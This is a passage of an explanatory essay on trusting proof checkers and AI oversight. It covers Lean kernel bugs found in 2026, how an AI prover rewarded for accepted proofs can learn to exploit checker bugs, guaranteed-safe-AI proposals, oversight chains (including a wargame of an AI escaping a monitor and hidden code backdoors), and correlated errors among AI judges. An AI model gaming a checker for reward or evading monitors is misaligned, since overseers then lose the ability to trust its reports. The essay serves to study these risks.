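The fault was in the official kernel's treatment of nested types. To check such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary version, and it dropped any parameter that the original type never used without checking it. The false proof hid an invalid expression in such a parameter. Nanoda did check these parameters, but when an expression extracted a field from a record, the old version of nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type, so it wrongly accepted the hidden expression. De Moura (2026) recounts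 in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the official kernel's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Lean4Lean had the same bug because Carneiro had copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types, the part he had not yet verified. De Moura thinks that completing the verification would have exposed the bug.

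A more worrying case appeared in August. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it forbids extracting data from a proof; otherwise two "equal" proofs could contain different numbers, which would then have to be equal too. The official kernel could skip this safeguard when it couldn't determine whether something was a statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that nanoda also accepted the resulting bogus proof. Both kernels appear to have had the same flaw, which is the kind of failure a second kernel is supposed to prevent. The developers believed that Lean4Lean did not share it.

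The same release fixed a bug in which the kernel's result when checking whether two expressions were equal could depend on its earlier comparisons. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent built two different exploits, both of which Nanoda caught.

Other faults were in software that Lean's kernel relied on. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could overflow one of Lean's internal counters to corrupt memory and potentially prove a contradiction. Old versions of GMP, a widely used library for large-number arithmetic, could also give wrong results in rare cases. Kernels that did not use Lean's runtime did not have the memory fault, and those that did not use GMP could catch the arithmetic errors. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a nonsensical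 proof that Lean marked as correct because of an error in a function for cutting up text, outside the kernel.

Carneiro lists fast arithmetic, field extraction and nested types as additions to the Lean 4 kernel, and these bugs involve all three. The additions made Lean faster, but they also created more places to look for mistakes.

### Why a searching prover is different

An honest author's mistakes have no particular connection to a checker's bugs. Suppose that one mistake in a million triggers a bug in the official kernel, and one in a million triggers an unrelated bug in nanoda. About one mistake in a trillion would then get past both. These odds offer little protection against a prover that tries many variations and keeps whatever the checkers accept, because it needs only one faulty proof to get past both kernels, as one did in July.

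An AI model can learn to exploit bugs in a proof checker without anyone intending it to. Developers can train a model by rewarding it for each proof that a checker accepts, and exploiting a bug earns the same reward as proving the theorem. The model may then learn to trigger even the checker's rarest errors. A second kernel still helps because the model has to get a false proof past both, but the benefit depends on how hard the model searches and how much the kernels have in common.

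Defenders can run the same search, and OpenAI's models found some of the August bugs before anyone is known to have misused them. A corrected kernel can also recheck old proofs quickly. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The summer's exploits relied on specially constructed input, and they are no reason to doubt the theorems that people and AI systems proved in Lean in 2026.

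### Is the regress unbroken?

DeMillo and Lipton think proof checkers have only hidden the problem. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof through a social process of reading, criticizing and using it. They wrote their new paper after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. In their view, "the infinite regress remains unbroken", and a proof is merely a dogmatic assertion unless people can trace and verify every link in it, including the software.

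They are right that no kernel ends the regress, and that the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's website goes too far. But they exaggerate what a user has to trust. Their list includes the reasoning of the AI model that wrote the proof, but nobody needs to trust that reasoning for the proof to be correct, because the kernel checks the finished proof wherever it came from. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of several manuscripts as evidence that the automated process is fragile. But according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, the three manuscripts withdrawn over a sign error were among those without Lean code.

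They wrongly attribute nanoda's failure to catch the false disproof in July to "shared architectural blind spots". The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug and that the proof exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work if users keep them up to date, since the attack needed two distinct bugs. His conclusion fits the July case, but the bogus proof that both kernels accepted in August would have given DeMillo and Lipton a much better example.

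Their argument is stronger for shared libraries, because mathematicians build new formal proofs on old ones, and a single false lemma in a widely used library could support any number of false theorems. This risk makes it important to recheck whole libraries with several kernels after each fix. But a checked proof is still more than an assertion, just as refereeing is still useful even though referees occasionally misread proofs.

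### Checking the wrong statement

None of these methods can catch a mistake in the specification, since every kernel starts from the same formal statement. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an example from a project on prime numbers. An inequality contained the term n^(3/2), but its formal version used whole-number division, which discards the remainder. Lean therefore computed 3/2 as 1, which turned the term into n. AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, quickly proved the resulting statement.

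The proof was correct. Tao thought the mistake probably came from a formal version that an AI coding assistant had written and he had not reviewed carefully enough. He called it a minor speed bump. As long as the final theorem was stated correctly, someone would have noticed the mistake when the lemma could not be used as intended later in the project. A human might also have become suspicious because the proof was so easy.

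Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made a similar mistake in stating Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the primes add up to the even number with a requirement that their sum minus the even number equal 0. Whole-number subtraction in Lean cannot go below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 appeared to work for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, but in a separate check of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

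DeMillo and Lipton point out that even careful mathematicians can take a long time to discover what they should have stated. In the 18th century, Euler stated that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, which gives 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside, which gives 4. Mathematicians took about another hundred years to define precisely which solids the formula covers.

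## Can people and AI systems verify that an AI is safe?

Nobody has yet written an exact definition of a safe AI system, and exact definitions can take a long time to reach. Mathematicians needed about a century to settle which solids Euler's formula covers. Even without one for AI safety, some researchers want to apply the methods of proof checkers to AI. Others use AI systems, rather than formal proofs, to help people supervise more capable AI systems.

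### Proofs from an untrusted AI

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that people should run a powerful AI system only if it comes with a proof that it meets their safety requirements. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The AI would find the proof and a simple program would check it, so the regress of verifiers would stop at that program, as it does at the kernel of a proof assistant.

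*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, with either a full proof or a proven limit on the probability of a violation.

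Suppose an AI system controls the burner under a tank of chemicals. The world model gives the tank's temperature for each setting of the burner, and the specification requires the temperature to stay below 50 degrees. The verifier proves that the AI never chooses a setting that would break this limit. A proof checker can confirm every step of the proof, but it cannot confirm that the real tank heats up as the model predicts, or that 50 degrees is a safe limit.

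Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For more complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI systems will have to learn or write the model. A learned model can predict well on average and still lead to unsafe decisions, so Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn models that can also be formally analyzed. Such an analysis would show what a model implies, but people would still have to check those implications against the world.

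The specification is no easier to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

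### Can a proof about a model reach the world?

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs hold only for simplified and uncertain models, and so guarantee nothing about the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would run as designed, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

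*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the framework, gives the best reply. It accepts that every model is imperfect, but points out that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model of the tank might predict only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the range the model allows covers everything the real tank can do, then whatever is safe across that whole range is safe in reality. Formal methods researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*. Engineers can also compare the model with measurements while the system runs, and switch to a simple backup controller if the two disagree.

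This answers Dickson if engineers can find limits that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. The post mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and a rough substitute with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's errors, and the robot's mistakes were harmless.

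People are much harder to model than rubber. A commenter on the same post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the proof should hold for all of them. But a set that covers everything readers might do after reading a chatbot's message would include harmful acts, so the verifier could approve hardly any messages. A narrower set might leave out something a reader actually does.

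The guarantee depends on a model, and the monitor tests whether that model is right. Another commenter on the post argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but that would be true only if the guarantee did not depend on a model.

Small errors in a model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the probability of the model being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Engineers can therefore verify a system for a short period at a time. For a self-driving car, for example, they might prove only that a backup controller could still stop the car safely after the next manoeuvre. A chatbot has no such fallback, because it cannot take back advice that someone has already followed.

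Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing alone, since testers also assume that future cases will resemble their tests. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI only has to predict the results of one plan to cause harm, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan.

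### Provable safety in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme on this approach since mid-2024. The agency originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. AI had also progressed faster than expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and verification. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

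Software is a sensible place to start because programmers can describe a program's behaviour far more exactly than a person's. Ammann cites seL4, a verified core for operating systems, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Even Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He is much more sceptical of plans that depend on modelling biology, which he thinks would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

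For machines controlled by neural networks, Ammann hopes to use *certificates* that are hard to find but easy to check. One kind works like a measure of energy. If the measure keeps falling until the machine reaches a safe resting state, the machine must settle there. An AI system can search for a suitable measure, and a small checker then only has to confirm that it keeps falling.

Tegmark describes another approach in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group used an automated tool to extract the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrite it as ordinary code. They then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers the extracted code, so the guarantee holds only if the code is run instead of the network. Addition also has an exact specification to check the code against, but safe behaviour in general does not.

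Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will mainly be trusting the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to audit. People also need a reason to believe that a proof is about the system they are using. With provable safety, the regress therefore ends at a small checker for the proof itself and at human judgment for everything the proof assumes.

### Debate and chains of overseers

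In scalable oversight, people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones without needing a formal specification. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that the judge can recognize a mistake once an opponent points it out, even if the judge would not have found it alone.

Overseers can also form a chain. A trusted AI system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one. The regress stops at the first overseer, which people have to trust on other grounds. Unlike the supervisors in Gumbau's tower, each overseer in this chain is weaker than the system it supervises.

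Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treat each link as a game between a *Guard*, which supervises, and a usually stronger *Houdini*, which tries to defeat the supervision. Both have Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

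1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating in a game differs from its general rating, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assumed that a model needs some minimum general ability to play a game at all, and that above this minimum its skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability before levelling off. They found this pattern in a simple counting game played by programs that models wrote. They then had language models play four games closer to real oversight, fitted lines to the results, and calculated how often the best possible chain would succeed if the final Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the first Guard's.

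| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret opponent | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two answers after three rounds of argument | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden flaw | Houdinis improve faster than Guards | 10.0% |
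| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The table's pattern for debate comes from questions about common misconceptions. On one of the three other sets of questions, more capable judges did hardly any better than less capable ones. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis produced more working flaws, but the flaws were no harder to spot.

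Nobody ran these chains from beginning to end. The general ratings of the models in the study span only 274 points, so any estimate for a 400-point gap relies on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The calculation also assumes that once a Guard wins, the stronger system can serve as the next trusted Guard. That is a large assumption, because finding a flaw in a program does not make its author trustworthy.

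### When extra levels help

A chain of overseers works only if every link holds. If each of ten links independently holds 90% of the time, the whole chain holds only 35% of the time. But adding levels narrows the capability gap between each Guard (the overseer) and its Houdini (the system it oversees), which makes each link more reliable.

Engels and colleagues work out which effect is larger. In the simplest case, a point of general ability adds one point to both players' ratings in the game. Let D be the general gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and b the Guard's advantage in the game over an equally capable Houdini. A chain with *n* levels then succeeds with probability

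(1 + 10^((D/n − b)/400))⁻ⁿ.

For a gap of 1,000 points and a Guard's advantage of 500, oversight succeeds about 5% of the time with one level, 25% with two, 44% with five and 39% with ten. Extra levels help at first, but each one can fail, so adding too many lowers the success rate. If neither side has an advantage, a single level is best, although it succeeds only 0.3% of the time.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do, so the best number of levels of oversight rises as the gap in ability grows. In Backdoor Code, two levels are best for a middle range of gaps, and one is best for larger gaps. Developers would need to measure how hard a particular task is to supervise before they add overseers, because a longer chain can be less reliable than a shorter one.

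### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Developers can also have several AI judges examine the same answer. The panel can reach the right verdict even if some judges are wrong, but adding judges helps little if they all miss the same errors, as in the earlier calculation with a shared blind spot.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. To measure similarity, the researchers gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form and calculated how far each model agreed with each judge beyond what their accuracy would explain. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher marks were partly deserved, because the more similar models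 also tended to be more accurate. After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, which were statistically significant for every judge.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, by 51% to 41%. Using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem, because Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

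In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in other collections of models. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

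Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking the others' answers against its own. It overrated weaker models because it accepted the mistakes they shared with it, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected their correct answers when its own were wrong. A judge that works through an answer's reasoning might do better, but the result is a reason for caution about using a weaker model to mark a stronger one.

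The value of a panel depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges join, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. More judges of the same kind could never raise that above about 2.6.

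Kohli had a panel of nine judges decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Standard methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors. Kohli counted the majority opinion of 100 people as correct, but people disagreed on some items, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

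Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges.

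More independence did not always make the panel more accurate. The three leading models reached 93.3% by majority vote, while the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%. On safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. Weaker judges can catch errors that stronger ones miss, but they can also outvote them when the stronger ones are right. Adding near-copies of existing judges helps little in either case, and even a unanimous panel provides less evidence than the same number of independent judges would. These studies measured ordinary mistakes, and a system that tried to mislead its judges could be harder to catch.

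### Known answers and a look inside

The researchers could find these shared mistakes only because they had answers that did not come from the judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing a panel on a small set of trusted examples before relying on it. These examples work like the marked can in the fuel-gauge test, because they can expose a mistake that every judge makes.

But the set has to be large enough. If all the judges share a mistake that affects 1% of cases, a random set of 100 examples has a 37% chance of including none of those cases. Someone also has to know the right answers, which becomes harder as AI systems take on work that people cannot do themselves. Developers can still use tasks whose results are easy to check, such as formal proofs, but a model that judges proofs well may be a poor judge of whether a plan is safe.

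Researchers can also look inside a model instead of judging only what it writes. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity, which consists of numbers, into readable text. This text may reveal something the model's answer leaves out, which every judge of the answer would miss. But the translation also comes from an AI model, and it may be wrong. To test it, researchers need cases where they already know what the model is representing.

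Anthropic says techniques of this kind make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. But without such tests, nobody can tell how much the techniques miss. Outside testers have also found gaps in how a leading laboratory monitors its own AI systems.
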